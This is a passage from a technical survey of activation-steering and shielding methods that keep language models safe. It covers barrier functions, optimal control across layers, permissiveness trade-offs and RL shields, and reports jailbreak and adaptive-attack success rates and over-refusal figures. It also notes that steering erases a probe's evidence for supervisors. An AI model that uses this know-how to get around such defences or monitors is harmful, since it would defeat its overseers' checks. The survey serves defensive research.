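which is a smooth function slightly below the smallest of the b's. With b₁ = 0.5, b₂ = 0.2 and κ = 10, B is 0.195. If B is at least zero, every single barrier is too. The combined region is a little smaller than it needs to be, by at most ln(K)/κ in the value of the barrier.

### What the barrier theorem assumes

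The theorem guarantees that the update keeps the activation in the combined safe region if it starts there, and otherwise shrinks the violation by a factor of at least e^α. With α = 0.01, the value in the main experiments, the guaranteed reduction is only about 1% per update.

Both parts assume that the barriers are smooth and that the activation moves only and exactly as commanded. The second assumption holds at the moment of correction, because the program overwrites the activation. But the model computes the next token's activation, which could be anywhere, and the equations do not include the model. Barrier control can keep a car safe because the engineer knows how the car responds to the brakes. Here the theorem covers only one correction at a time and does not rule out the next activation landing outside the region again.

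The correction also differs from the one in the proof. The program checks the barrier at hₜ but takes its step from hₜ₋₁. A linear barrier, b = 2 − score, shows the effect with α = 0.01:

- The score rises from 1.5 to 3. The constraint requires a movement of −0.01 or less, so the new score is 1.49. The activation is safe immediately, far better than a 1% reduction.
- The score falls from 4 to 3. This movement already satisfies the constraint, so the program leaves the score at 3, which is still unsafe.

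Unlike LiSeCo, BarrierSteer does not guarantee that the activation is in the safe region after steering. When the boundary is curved, the constraint is also approximate, because it uses the slope of b at one point and the slope can change over the length of the step.

The other condition is that the learned barrier captures safety. Tran and colleagues state that their guarantees depend on this condition and do not establish worst-case safety for text. They also train on labels for whole replies, so the harmless opening of an unsafe reply is labelled unsafe too. The same automatic classifier labelled the training replies and judged the final results, so the tests would not reveal its mistakes.

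### How well the barriers worked

The tests used harmful requests that were not in the training data, presented through nine known attack methods that were. Training did not use an adaptive attack, which adjusts to the defended model. The table gives percentages. "Harmless refused" is the share of requests refused on a benchmark of harmless requests that look suspicious, and "Maths" is accuracy on school-level problems.

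| Model | Known attacks succeed: none / SaP / BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack succeeds: none / SaP / BarrierSteer | Harmless refused: none / BarrierSteer | Maths: none / BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5 / 8.0 / 0.0 | 70 / 67 / 53 | 28.0 / 32.0 | 74.2 / 73.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2 / 23.9 / 0.8 | 74 / 70 / 20 | 20.4 / 21.0 | 64.2 / 62.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1 / 6.9 / 1.3 | 72 / 76 / 2 | 41.6 / 43.4 | 20.9 / 20.9 |
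| Qwen 2 1.5B | 23.9 / 5.4 / 0.7 | 62 / 63 / 25 | 27.6 / 29.4 | 24.9 / 13.0 |

This is among the best results against known attacks for any steering method discussed so far, and most models lose little performance. However, Qwen's accuracy on mathematics halved. SaP and ordinary additive steering caused a similar drop there, and setting α ten times lower did not prevent it.

The adaptive attack better indicates what a determined user could do. It still succeeded about half the time on Gemma, though the rate varied widely between training runs. The theorem applies equally to all four models and both types of attack, so it cannot explain why one combination of model and attack has a 0% success rate and another has 53%. The difference must come from how well the barriers describe unsafe activations, or from what the model does after the correction.

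Tran and colleagues also used the same barriers only to trigger a fixed steering vector, much as CAST does, and this was considerably weaker. Detection was identical in both cases, so adjusting the direction and size of each push contributes to the gains. In another experiment, they trained separate barriers for 14 categories of harm on Qwen. On average, a single barrier reduced the rate of harmful replies from 22.8% to 4.7%, and all 14 combined reduced it to 0.9%. When the barriers were linear probes instead of neural networks, all 14 combined reduced it to 2.9%.

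The exact formula makes BarrierSteer fast. Each steered token took an extra 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 191 for SaP with 100 search steps and 140 with one.

### Planning across layers

LiSeCo corrects each layer's activation without accounting for how later layers will change the correction. A linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller from the 1960s, does account for this. Skifstad, Yang and Chou applied it to steering in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (April 2026).

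They choose a reference path, the average activations of wanted examples at each layer. Close to this path, a layer behaves approximately like a matrix Aₖ, so a deviation d from the path changes according to

dₖ₊₁ ≈ Aₖdₖ + uₖ

where uₖ is the push. The regulator chooses the pushes that minimise a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared pushes. It computes them backwards from the last layer, so that each push takes account of how later layers will magnify or shrink it.

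The regulator balances the remaining deviation from the target against the size of its push, so it may not remove the deviation completely. Suppose a layer doubles a deviation of 1, and the regulator chooses the push u that minimizes (2 + u)² + u². The best push is −1, which leaves a deviation of 1 and gives a total of 2. Removing the deviation completely would take a push of −2 and give a total of 4. LiSeCo instead treats the boundary as a strict limit.

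When steering, the program measures the activation's score along a unit vector vₖ at each layer and applies

uₖ = (targetₖ − vₖ·hₖ) Kₖvₖ

The matrix Kₖ comes from the plan. Computing it again for each prompt would be slow, so Skifstad and colleagues compute it once. They justify this by comparing how the same layer of Gemma 2 2B responds to small changes under different prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity was about 0.8 in early and late layers, but only about 0.5 in the middle layers, even for prompts on the same subject.

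Their theorem bounds the size of the deviation at layer k:

|dₖ| ≤ P(1,k)·|d₁| + sum over earlier layers i of P(i+1,k)·(eᵢ + ½Lᵢ|dᵢ|²)

P measures how much the controlled layers between two points can magnify a deviation. The error eᵢ comes from treating the averages as a path, which no actual run of the model has to follow. Lᵢ measures how curved layer i is. Early errors fade if the controlled layers shrink deviations strongly enough. Otherwise, the bound can become too large to be useful.

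The inequality is proved, but its constants are not known. Skifstad and colleagues estimated each Lᵢ as the largest value in a sample and checked the bound on ten runs of Gemma 2 2B, where it held at every layer. A prompt outside the sample could have a larger Lᵢ. The theorem also assumes a controller that responds to the whole deviation, but the steering formula responds only to the part along vₖ. The plan covers one pass through the layers, which produces one token. The program applies the plan again at the next token, but the bound does not cover errors carried from one token to the next.

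A PID controller is simpler and needs no model of the layers. Its push combines the current error, the accumulated past error and the latest change in the error. Skifstad and colleagues compared an existing version, which computes its signals in advance and so cannot respond to the actual activation, with their own, which measures the error during generation. The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations.

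| Model | No steering | PID, computed in advance | PID, measured error | Linear-quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.16 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.14 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.26 | 3.52 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

The regulator also improved the combined score for truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA. The score rose from 53 to 76 on Qwen 2.5 14B, compared with 61 for the PID controller with measured error, and from 55 to 85 on the 32-billion-parameter version. But the regulator reduced accuracy on a general-knowledge test from 78.8% to 71.7% on the smaller model and from 82.8% to 75.4% on the larger.

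### From activation to whole text

A developer needs four claims to conclude that a reply is acceptable because an activation is in the right place. Each claim depends on the one before it, and the methods support them to very different degrees.

| Claim | LiSeCo | MERA | BarrierSteer | Linear-quadratic regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The activation is in the chosen region | Proved for every run | Proved for every steered activation | Not proved; one correction towards it is, under a local model | Not proved; distance from a path bounded, with estimated constants |
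| The probe's reading is correct there | Assumed; accuracy measured only on unsteered text | Assumed; error measured only on unsteered text | Assumed | Assumed for the direction vₖ |
| The next tokens are acceptable | Assumed, through the lemma | Measured, for short answers | Not measured separately | Not measured separately |
| The whole text is acceptable | Measured | Not tested on long replies | Measured | Measured |

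Most of the proofs are in the first row, where the program has complete control. The other rows rely on assumptions and test results. MERA's calibration adds a statistical guarantee to the third row, but only for average accuracy. The feedback controllers improve only the first row. A tighter bound on the activation does little to help a supervisor if the region includes activations that lead to forbidden text.

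Steering also weakens the second row, because it destroys the evidence that the probe provided. The two earlier drafts scored 0.55 and 0.60, and only the first revealed a salary. If the allowed maximum is 0.50, LiSeCo moves both activations until each scores exactly 0.50. The scores then satisfy the specification in every run, and would even if the probe had learned nothing about private data. After steering, a low score is no longer a measurement and confirms only that the program performed the subtraction.

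A second probe at the same layer, with vector w₂, may not be independent either. The push changes its score by

(c − w·h)(w₂·w) / |w|²

which is zero only if the two vectors are perpendicular. Two probes trained on the same labels will usually point in similar directions, so steering to satisfy one tends to satisfy the other as well. A developer can keep the reading from before the push, which still shows that the model was heading somewhere unwanted. Whether the push worked is a separate matter, and the evidence for that has to come from the text itself, preferably from a judge that did not supply the probe's training labels.

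## The trade-off between permissiveness and safety

In supervisory control theory, one supervisor is more permissive than another if it allows every event sequence that the other allows and at least one more. This comparison applies only to supervisors that keep the plant within its specification, so a supervisor that allows even one forbidden sequence is ruled out, however many other sequences it allows. The comparison also doesn't account for how often anyone would use a given sequence.

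By this standard, additive steering never reduces permissiveness, because softmax leaves every text possible. In the CAST tests, constant steering made the smaller Qwen 1.5 Chat refuse 96% of harmless prompts, yet the set of texts it could produce stayed the same. A useful measure for steering has to account for how often the model produces each kind of output. The most direct one is over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. For developers, "as permissive as possible" means the best balance between over-refusal, the harm that still gets through, and the loss of quality in other answers.

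### Three thresholds and a price

Suppose a service handles 100,000 conversations, 100 of them harmful, and the model refuses whenever the probe fires. The error rates in this table are invented.

| Threshold | Miss rate (invented) | False-alarm rate (invented) | Harmful conversations missed | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 5% | 2 | 4,995 |
| Middle | 10% | 1% | 10 | 999 |
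| High | 30% | 0.1% | 30 | 100 |

Lowering the threshold stops more harmful conversations but causes more needless refusals. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one stops 20 more harmful conversations and adds 899 needless refusals, or about 45 for each extra conversation stopped. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one stops 8 more and adds 3,996, or about 500 for each. The high threshold is therefore best if missing a harmful conversation is less bad than about 45 needless refusals, the low one if it is worse than about 500, and the middle one if it is somewhere in between.

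The error rates don't determine how many harmless requests it is acceptable to refuse in order to catch one more harmful conversation. That number should be much higher for help with a nerve agent than for an offensive joke, and the people harmed are often not the users who get refused. A hard safety constraint allows no misses, however many harmless requests are refused. Even the low threshold would violate it, because it misses two harmful conversations.

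Developers usually decide indirectly how much permissiveness to give up for safety. Kramár and colleagues' tenfold weight on false alarms, applied to the error rates in this example, makes one missed attack as bad as about 100 needless refusals, because harmless conversations are about 1,000 times as common as attacks. *PatchBench* (2026), which measures the side effects of changing activations, sets its steering strength on validation data to maximize refusals of harmful prompts while limiting the loss of response quality, so the strength depends on how much loss is allowed.

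### Threshold and strength

The threshold determines which conversations the program steers, and the strength determines how steering affects them. Suppose the model never refuses without steering, and that at the middle threshold a weak push makes it refuse in 70% of steered conversations and a strong push in 99%. With the weak push, the model answers 37 of the 100 harmful conversations, 10 that the probe missed and 27 in which steering failed. With the strong push, it answers about 11, and no strength can reduce this below the 10 that the probe missed. With a lower threshold and the weak push, it would still answer about 31.

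Steering strength also affects harmless conversations in which the probe fires. Weak steering causes about 700 needless refusals, and strong steering causes about 990. In roughly 300 other harmless conversations, the weakly steered model still answers, but its answer may be worse than usual. A test that counts only refusals would not detect any drop in quality.

Some designs combine the two controls. In LiSeCo, the boundary that decides whether to steer also determines how far. *DIAL* (2026) does something similar for instructions such as "keep it short". At each token, a small network produces a direction and a threshold, and the program raises the activation's score to the threshold if it is lower. The user sets an adherence level, which shifts the threshold. During training, the network learns to imitate probabilities proportional to

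(probability without the instruction)^(1 − level) × (probability with it)^level

A level of 1 corresponds to ordinary prompting. If only two words are possible and the instruction raises the probability of one from 20% to 60%, a level of 0.5 raises it to 38% and a level of 2 raises it to 90%. The user still has to choose the level, but it is easier to interpret than a raw steering coefficient. According to *DIAL*, raising such a coefficient does not reliably produce more of the wanted behaviour and can make the text less fluent.

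### A bound on alignment and a bound on helpfulness

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, analyse strength mathematically. They score each possible answer +1 if it is aligned (for instance, a refusal of a harmful request) and −1 if it is not. B is the average score, so a model that gives aligned answers 75% of the time has B = 0.5. If B₀ is the value without steering and r is the steering coefficient, their first theorem states that

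B ≥ tanh(Δλr + arctanh B₀)

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight in the middle, so alignment improves roughly in proportion to r until it approaches its maximum. The constant λ converts r into the size of the resulting change in the last layer's vector.

The constant Δ is a margin. The main assumption is that, for each unit of that change, steering raises the logit of every aligned answer by at least Δ more than the logit of any misaligned one. Geometrically, this means the direction of the change perfectly separates aligned answers from misaligned ones.

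The proof is short. If the gap between the logits grows by at least Δλr, softmax multiplies the odds of an aligned answer by at least exp(Δλr). Converting these odds back into an average score gives

B ≥ tanh(Δλr/2 + arctanh B₀)

which has a factor of one half that is missing from the theorem as stated. The difference matters. With B₀ = −0.5, Δλ = 1 and r = 2, the odds of an aligned answer rise from 1/3 to 2.46, a probability of 71%. The formula in the theorem promises 95%.

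The second theorem concerns helpfulness, defined as the probability of the correct answer to an unrelated question. If P₀ is this probability without steering, then

P(correct) ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀)·k·(1 + (λσβ)²r²/2))

σ measures how much steering disturbs the logits, β depends on the question, and k is a number below 1 that loosens the bound. The bound holds with probability 1 − 2/T, where T is the number of likely answers considered.

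The assumption this time is that steering affects the likely answers at random. The square comes from averaging these effects. Suppose there are two equally likely wrong answers and steering changes their logits, relative to the correct one, by +x and −x. Their combined weight is multiplied by (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2, which is about 1 + x²/2 for small x because the terms proportional to x cancel.

Wolf and colleagues conclude that weak steering is worthwhile because alignment rises linearly while helpfulness falls only quadratically. The theorems do not quite establish this, because an upper bound on helpfulness does not rule out a large loss when steering is weak (small r). The bound can also be too loose to show any loss. With P₀ = 0.8, k = 0.45 and λσβ = 0.5, it is 90% without steering and drops below the true starting value of 80% only when r exceeds 3.1. The claim about weak steering therefore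 depends on experiments.

### How well the bounds hold up

Wolf and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B, before any safety training, towards refusing harmful instructions and disagreeing with racist statements, and steered the chat version the opposite way. In each case, the average score followed an S-shaped curve, and a steering coefficient of 2.5 was enough to change its sign. With the same vectors, the probability of correct answers to multiple-choice questions on law, genetics and computer science fell roughly as a parabola, and the drop at 2.5 was still moderate. They found similar patterns in programming tasks and in a second model family, Llama 3.1 8B.

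These results support the shapes of the curves more than the theorems behind them. The curves fitted the alignment data with Δλ between 0.5 and 3, but direct measurements of the logits gave only 0.1 to 0.4. Including the missing factor of one half would double the fitted values and widen the gap. In the test with harmful instructions, the program always chose the most probable token, so each instruction switched from one outcome to the other at a single steering strength. The smooth curve came from averaging 100 instructions with different switching points. The main helpfulness test compared only the probabilities of the letters A to D, so it could not detect a refusal.

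Taimeskhanov and colleagues provide part of what the helpfulness bound lacks. They prove that, in their simplified model, weak steering of strength α increases the average prediction error by

½ × (average variance of the slopes mᵢ) × α²

where mᵢ is the rate at which steering changes the logit of token i. For small α this is the actual loss and not just a bound. There is no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model is already at the lowest possible error, where small changes have only second-order effects. Real models showed the same U-shape near zero on a million tokens of web text. With very strong steering, the error levelled off because the output no longer depended on the prompt. The frequency of the wanted concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, although some models drifted into strings of punctuation.

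They suggest choosing the steering strength in two steps. The developer first rules out strengths that make the output degenerate, then picks the one that most increases the wanted behaviour within a fixed limit on quality loss. Like MERA's calibration, this makes the criterion explicit, although someone still has to set the limit.

The evidence is less favourable to the assumption that side effects are random. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. Weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests, and reversing the direction removed or reversed the improvement. If the effects were random from question to question, they would largely cancel over a whole test. The finding is compatible with the result about average error, since steering can help on one kind of text and hurt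 on another. But it means the loss on a particular task may be linear in the steering strength, even when the strength is near zero.

The random-effect assumption is least plausible for over-refusal. A refusal vector favours refusals on harmless prompts too, so its effect there is systematic.

### Why stronger steering does not give a guarantee

Wolf and colleagues describe their first theorem as a guarantee of alignment against any adversarial prompt, provided that the steering is strong enough. For a reply of N tokens, they show that the probability of a misaligned reply is at most ε if

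r > (ln(N/ε) + ln((1 − B₀)/(1 + B₀))) / (Δλ)

and the margin assumption holds at every token. For 1,000 tokens, ε = 1%, B₀ = −0.5 and Δλ = 1, r must exceed 12.6. With the largest directly measured Δλ, 0.4, it must exceed 31. By their own estimate, helpfulness already falls sharply at coefficients between 1 and 10. And the result would still be only a probabilistic guarantee.

The margin assumption can also fail. In the earlier medical example, steering towards caution raised the logit of "stop taking it", which was forbidden, by more than that of a direct answer, which was permitted. An appendix to the paper handles such cases by subtracting a penalty from the lower bound on B:

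penalty = 2δ·exp(Mλr)

Here δ is the initial probability of the misclassified answers relative to the aligned ones, and M limits how strongly steering can favour the misclassified answers. Suppose δ is 0.1% and Mλ is 0.5. At r = 2.5 the penalty is only 0.007, but at r = 12.6 it exceeds 1 and the theorem no longer guarantees even a positive average score. Imperfect separation therefore limits how strong steering can be while the theorem's guarantee still holds.

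### Leaving harmless prompts alone

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, try to avoid the trade-off by making the push depend on the activation:

h′ = h + λDh

In this formula, λ is the steering strength and D is a matrix learned from examples. The goal is for Dh to be zero for harmless prompts and equal to a refusal vector for harmful ones.

Suppose activations have three numbers, and the third is always zero for harmless prompts. A matrix that uses only the third number then leaves every harmless activation unchanged, whatever λ is. If a harmful prompt's third number is 0.5, the matrix can turn it into a push towards refusal. The directions in which harmless activations have no component form a null space. Sheng and colleagues find this space from a sample of harmless prompts, restrict D to it, and use regression to bring Dh as close as possible to the refusal vector when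 the prompt is harmful.

Real activations vary at least a little in almost every direction, so the method treats the directions with the least variation as if they had none. The push on harmless prompts is therefore small but not zero, and it may be larger for kinds of harmless prompts missing from the sample. A harmful prompt whose activation resembles those of harmless prompts also gets only a small push.

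The tests used 100 harmful questions, each disguised by seven known attack methods. All figures in the table are percentages. "Harmless answered" is the share of questions answered from XSTest, a set of safe questions that look suspicious, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

| Model | Attacks blocked: none / always / CAST / AlphaSteer | Harmless answered: none / always / CAST / AlphaSteer | School maths correct: none / always / CAST / AlphaSteer |
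|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 / 100 / 80.6 / 91.9 | 92.4 / 4.0 / 90.0 / 91.2 | 81 / 65 / 0 / 84 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.6 / 100 / 67.3 / 97.3 | 97.2 / 71.6 / 93.6 / 95.6 | 96 / 1 / 0 / 95 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.7 / 99.4 / 73.0 / 98.2 | 82.0 / 6.0 / 76.4 / 79.2 | 79 / 0 / 0 / 79 |

AlphaSteer protects almost as well as constant steering, with almost none of its over-refusal. In these tests, it improved the trade-off between safety and permissiveness, which adjusting the strength of a fixed vector cannot do. It did worst on harmful requests written in cipher, blocking only 63% of them on Llama.

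CAST scored zero in mathematics on all three models, even though it still answered most of the suspicious-looking questions. Sheng and colleagues believe that its trigger mistook mathematics for harmful prompts. If so, a threshold that works well on one kind of harmless prompt can fail completely on another. The zeros could also reflect how they configured CAST, which competes with their own method, AlphaSteer. All seven attacks predate AlphaSteer, so the results do not show how well it would withstand an attack designed against it.

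The null-space approach works when there is a distinct group of prompts to leave alone, but some behaviours, such as truthfulness, concern nearly every prompt. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) applies a similar constraint to steering in the attention mechanism, where the model compares each position's query with the keys of earlier tokens to set how much attention each token gets. Steering the query shifts attention away from the few tokens that matter most. In the paper's data, fewer than 30 of about 250 tokens received 80% of the attention.

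Removing the main directions along which keys vary protected the model's other abilities but also removed most of the steering effect, even when those directions accounted for only 20% of the variation. Luo and colleagues therefore remove only the parts of the steering vector that shift attention from important tokens to unimportant ones. They report that this cuts the loss of ability by a factor of five to seven and keeps over 95% of the steering effect.

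### Choosing what to protect

When some side effects are unavoidable, a developer can try to direct them to where they do least harm. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define the damage from moving an activation from h to x as

(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where the matrix Σ sets the cost of a change in each direction. Their method, COAST, fixes the activation's length and how closely it must align with the steering vector, then searches for the x that does the least damage.

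Suppose, ignoring the constraint on length, that two numbers must rise by a total of 1, and that the penalty is 9 times the squared change in the first number plus the squared change in the second. Raising each by 0.5 gives a penalty of 2.5, while raising them by 0.1 and 0.9 gives only 0.9. If the weights were swapped, the best changes would be 0.9 and 0.1. In COAST, Σ normally comes from activations on general text, which heavily penalizes changes in the directions that the model uses most. Whoever chooses Σ is deciding which abilities to protect, so a hospital could estimate it from medical text instead.

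The measure seems good, since its correlation with accuracy on Qwen 2.5 14B was stronger than −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. COAST was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than plain vector addition at the same steering success. However, a simpler method that rotates the activation towards the steering vector without changing its length did almost as well. On Llama 3.2 3B, averaged over strengths, it had 52.7% steering success and 60.1% accuracy, against 54.8% and 60.4% for COAST. Most of the advantage over addition therefore appears to come from preserving the length. These experiments steered models towards complying with harmful requests, so the figures may differ for safety steering.

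In a broader comparison with less encouraging results, Yang and colleagues found no activation steering method that had a stronger effect than prompting without also having greater side effects. The table shows some of their results for Gemma 2 2B, with everyday concepts as targets. A language model scored each property from 0 to 2, and the figures are changes from the unsteered model's scores.

| Method | Gain in wanted concept | Loss of relevance: English / other languages | Loss of fluency, English |
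|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Adding a difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Learned vector with a learned gate (A-PSR) | 1.31 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 |

Adding a difference of average activations, the standard way to make a steering vector, did worse than prompting in every column. In languages other than English, its effect was the same but the loss of relevance more than doubled, so a steering strength chosen on English prompts can reduce relevance too much in other languages. The comparison did not include AlphaSteer or COAST. Its overall score for side effects weights eleven measures equally, so a developer who cared mainly about one of them might rank the methods differently.

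### What a safe supervisor has to give up

Under a hard constraint, over-refusal results partly from imperfect observation. A supervisor that must stop every private message also has to block harmless messages that get the same probe reading, as with drafts A and B. Changing the steering strength does not help, because it affects both drafts alike. With a better probe, the supervisor would block fewer harmless messages.

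The operator can still make each false alarm less disruptive. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adds a second steering vector, which moves the model from a bare refusal towards a constructive alternative. On Llama 3.1, harmful content got through least often with the refusal vector alone, but the model rarely offered an alternative. With the second vector alone, the model offered alternatives much more often, but harmful content also got through most often. The developers chose strengths of 1.5 for refusal and 1.0 for alternatives as a "balanced configuration". An operator more worried about harmful content could reasonably choose different strengths.

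Even with a hard constraint, there may be several best supervisors. In the example of the confidential file and the public forum, suppose the file holds a company's payroll records. The supervisor that allows reading but not posting suits payroll clerks, who need the records, while the one that allows posting but not reading suits recruiters, who need to post job advertisements.

The company could count needless refusals and choose the supervisor with fewer. But if it has many more recruiters than clerks, the clerks lose a tool they need every day. The company would have to judge whose work matters to decide whether that is acceptable.

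Gu and Zhu's harness combines a hard constraint with a penalty. It first rules out every unsafe supervisor, then looks for the one with the lowest expected penalty among those that remain. A developer who relies on steering cannot rule out unsafe supervisors first, because no combination of probe threshold and steering strength prevents the forbidden behaviour on every run. The penalty therefore has to account for the harm itself as well as the inconvenience of preventing it.

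## Comparison with shielding in safe reinforcement learning

Shielding, the closest established method to probe-triggered steering, also rules out unsafe choices before optimising. It comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Such an agent has to try bad actions to find out that they are bad, which is unacceptable if it drives a car. A shield is a separate component that stops the agent from taking unsafe actions, both during learning and afterwards. Some newer shields are designed to work with unreliable sensors, and a supervisor that relies on a probe has the same problem because the probe can be wrong.

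### Computing a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses a hot-water tank as an example. The tank holds 100 litres. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. To limit wear, the agent must wait at least three seconds after opening or closing the valve before changing it again. The tank must never overflow or run dry. Within these limits, the agent tries to save energy, and it has to learn how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

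The designer computes the shield in advance, in four steps:

1. Write the safety specification as an automaton. For the tank, it records how recently the valve changed.
2. Write a second automaton, the abstraction, which describes how the water level can change. It needs no probabilities and no information about energy.
3. Combine the two into a game in which the environment chooses each observation and the agent chooses each action. The agent loses if it ever violates the specification. The tank's game has 602 states.
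4. Find the winning region W, which contains every state from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does.

In game state g, after observation l, the shield allows the actions

{a : the state that follows (g, l, a) is in W}

The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. With maximum inflow and no outflow, the level would rise from 93 to 99 litres in three seconds, but from 94 it could reach 100. The shield also forbids closing the valve when the level is below 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could then empty the tank.

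A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. The agent can also submit a ranking of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on robots in small grids, a simulated car, an Atari game and the tank. The shielded agents never violated their specifications, and most of them learned faster than unshielded ones. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of its training.

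### How a shield differs from a supervisor

If observations are treated as uncontrollable events and actions as controllable ones, the pruning procedure of supervisory control yields the winning region. The shield is also maximally permissive. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that it blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the abstraction, whatever the agent did next. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) traces shielding back partly to the formal supervision of control software.

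A supervisor that disables an event leaves the plant to do something else, whereas a post-posed shield chooses the replacement, which is closer to forcing. This difference hardly changes the computation, because *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) derives both types of shield from the same maximally permissive strategy. The replacement therefore always comes from a set of actions already proved safe. When steering turns an answer into a refusal, the language model itself writes the replacement, so no such set exists.

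Nonblocking is also a weaker requirement for shields than for supervisors. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a shield "non-blocking" if it always leaves the agent at least one permitted action. A shield that only lets a robot stand still meets this condition, but a nonblocking supervisor must also keep it possible to complete the task.

Anand and colleagues extend shields to requirements that something good eventually happens, such as a robot reaching its charging station. Their shield shifts the probabilities of the robot's actions towards progress, by an amount that the user can adjust while the robot is running. This adjustable amount resembles steering strength, and a shift in probability is enough for this purpose. If the robot heads for the charger with a probability of at least 5% at each opportunity, the chance that it has not done so after 100 opportunities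 is at most about 0.6%. The same arithmetic is a problem for steering when the aim is to keep something from ever happening, because an event with a 5% probability at each opportunity has about a 99.4% chance of happening at least once in 100 opportunities.

### Tracking every possible state

The tank's shield can read the water level, but *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) builds shields for agents that observe only part of their situation, such as a maze robot that can detect only whether it is on a trap or at the exit. The shield keeps a list of all the states consistent with the actions and observations so far. It allows an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, the updated list is one from which the agent can still satisfy the specification. This list is the same as a supervisor's current-state estimate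 under partial observation.

Computing this shield requires the designer to know which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are. The designer's model can safely include transitions that never occur if the agent only has to avoid bad states, but it must include exactly the possible transitions if the agent also has to reach a goal.

The table gives the average number of violations across six small simulated tasks, for one learning algorithm and 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation per episode.

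| Setting | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

Carr and colleagues also gave some agents the list of possible states but no shield. These agents often learned faster than agents without the list, but with no component to block unsafe actions, they still took them.

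The method slows down as the number of states grows, because the number of possible lists grows exponentially. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) reports that the shield for a maze with 101 states took 10 minutes to compute, and the one for 257 states took 105 minutes. With 401 states, the computation exceeded the time limit. Splitting that maze into regions, with a shield for each, reduced the time to 27 minutes.

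A probe would be almost useless to a shield of this kind. If the probe occasionally misses private data and occasionally fires when there is none, no reading can rule out either the presence or the absence of private data, however long the text is. The shield would therefore have to block every message, as the supervisor without a probe did. Even a probe that is right 99% of the time would not change this, because the shield does not account for how likely each state is.

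### Sensors that report a set of states

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses a small simulated robot in place of an aircraft that follows the centreline of a taxiway. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the robot's heading and its distance from the line, which together give 15 possible states. Conformal prediction, the calibration method that can also set a probe's threshold, turns each estimate into a set of states that contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

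The designer first computes a shield for a robot whose state is always known. The conformal shield allows an action only if this first shield would allow it in every state in the set. Sometimes the conformal shield allows no action, and the robot is stuck until a person or a backup system takes over.

The paper proves a safety bound for whole runs, but only for perfect perception. Suppose that, after each allowed action, the risk of an accident within the shield's planning horizon is at most λ, provided the robot then acts as safely as possible. If the robot starts safely and never gets stuck, the probability of an accident within n steps is at most

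1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

With 20 steps and λ = 10%, the strictest value tested, this is 88%, which is not very reassuring. Scarbro and colleagues leave the corresponding guarantee for imperfect perception to future work.

The shield's performance depends heavily on the chosen confidence level. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) tested it on 20-step runs in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. With 99.5% confidence, 12.5% of runs failed and 85.5% got stuck. With 95% confidence, no runs got stuck, but 75% failed. A higher confidence level makes the sets of states larger, so it is harder to find an action that is safe in every state.

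### Carrying the sensor's error rates forward

Scarbro and Mangal propose a shield that uses the whole history of sensor readings and accounts for how probable each state is. They assume the designer knows the dynamics exactly and has to estimate only the sensor's errors.

For each true state s and reading o, the designer counts how often the sensor gave o in labelled examples of s. A Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions that is valid for any sample size, then gives lower and upper limits for the true probability of o in s.

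At run time, the shield keeps track of beliefs. A belief b gives each state s a probability b(s), which the shield updates by Bayes' rule after every action and reading. Because the error rates are known only within limits, many beliefs fit the same history. Let B be the set of all of them, and let Ω(s) be the set of actions that are safe in state s. The shield allows an action a if

minimum over all b in B of (sum of b(s) over the states s with a in Ω(s)) ≥ β

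In other words, the action must be safe with a probability of at least β under even the least favourable belief.

Scarbro and Mangal give a two-state example, which carries over to private data. Suppose the probability that an assistant's context is free of private data is between 40% and 60%. The probe stays silent in 70 to 90% of clean contexts and in 20 to 40% of contexts with private data. After one silent reading, the lowest possible probability of a clean context is

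(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 54%

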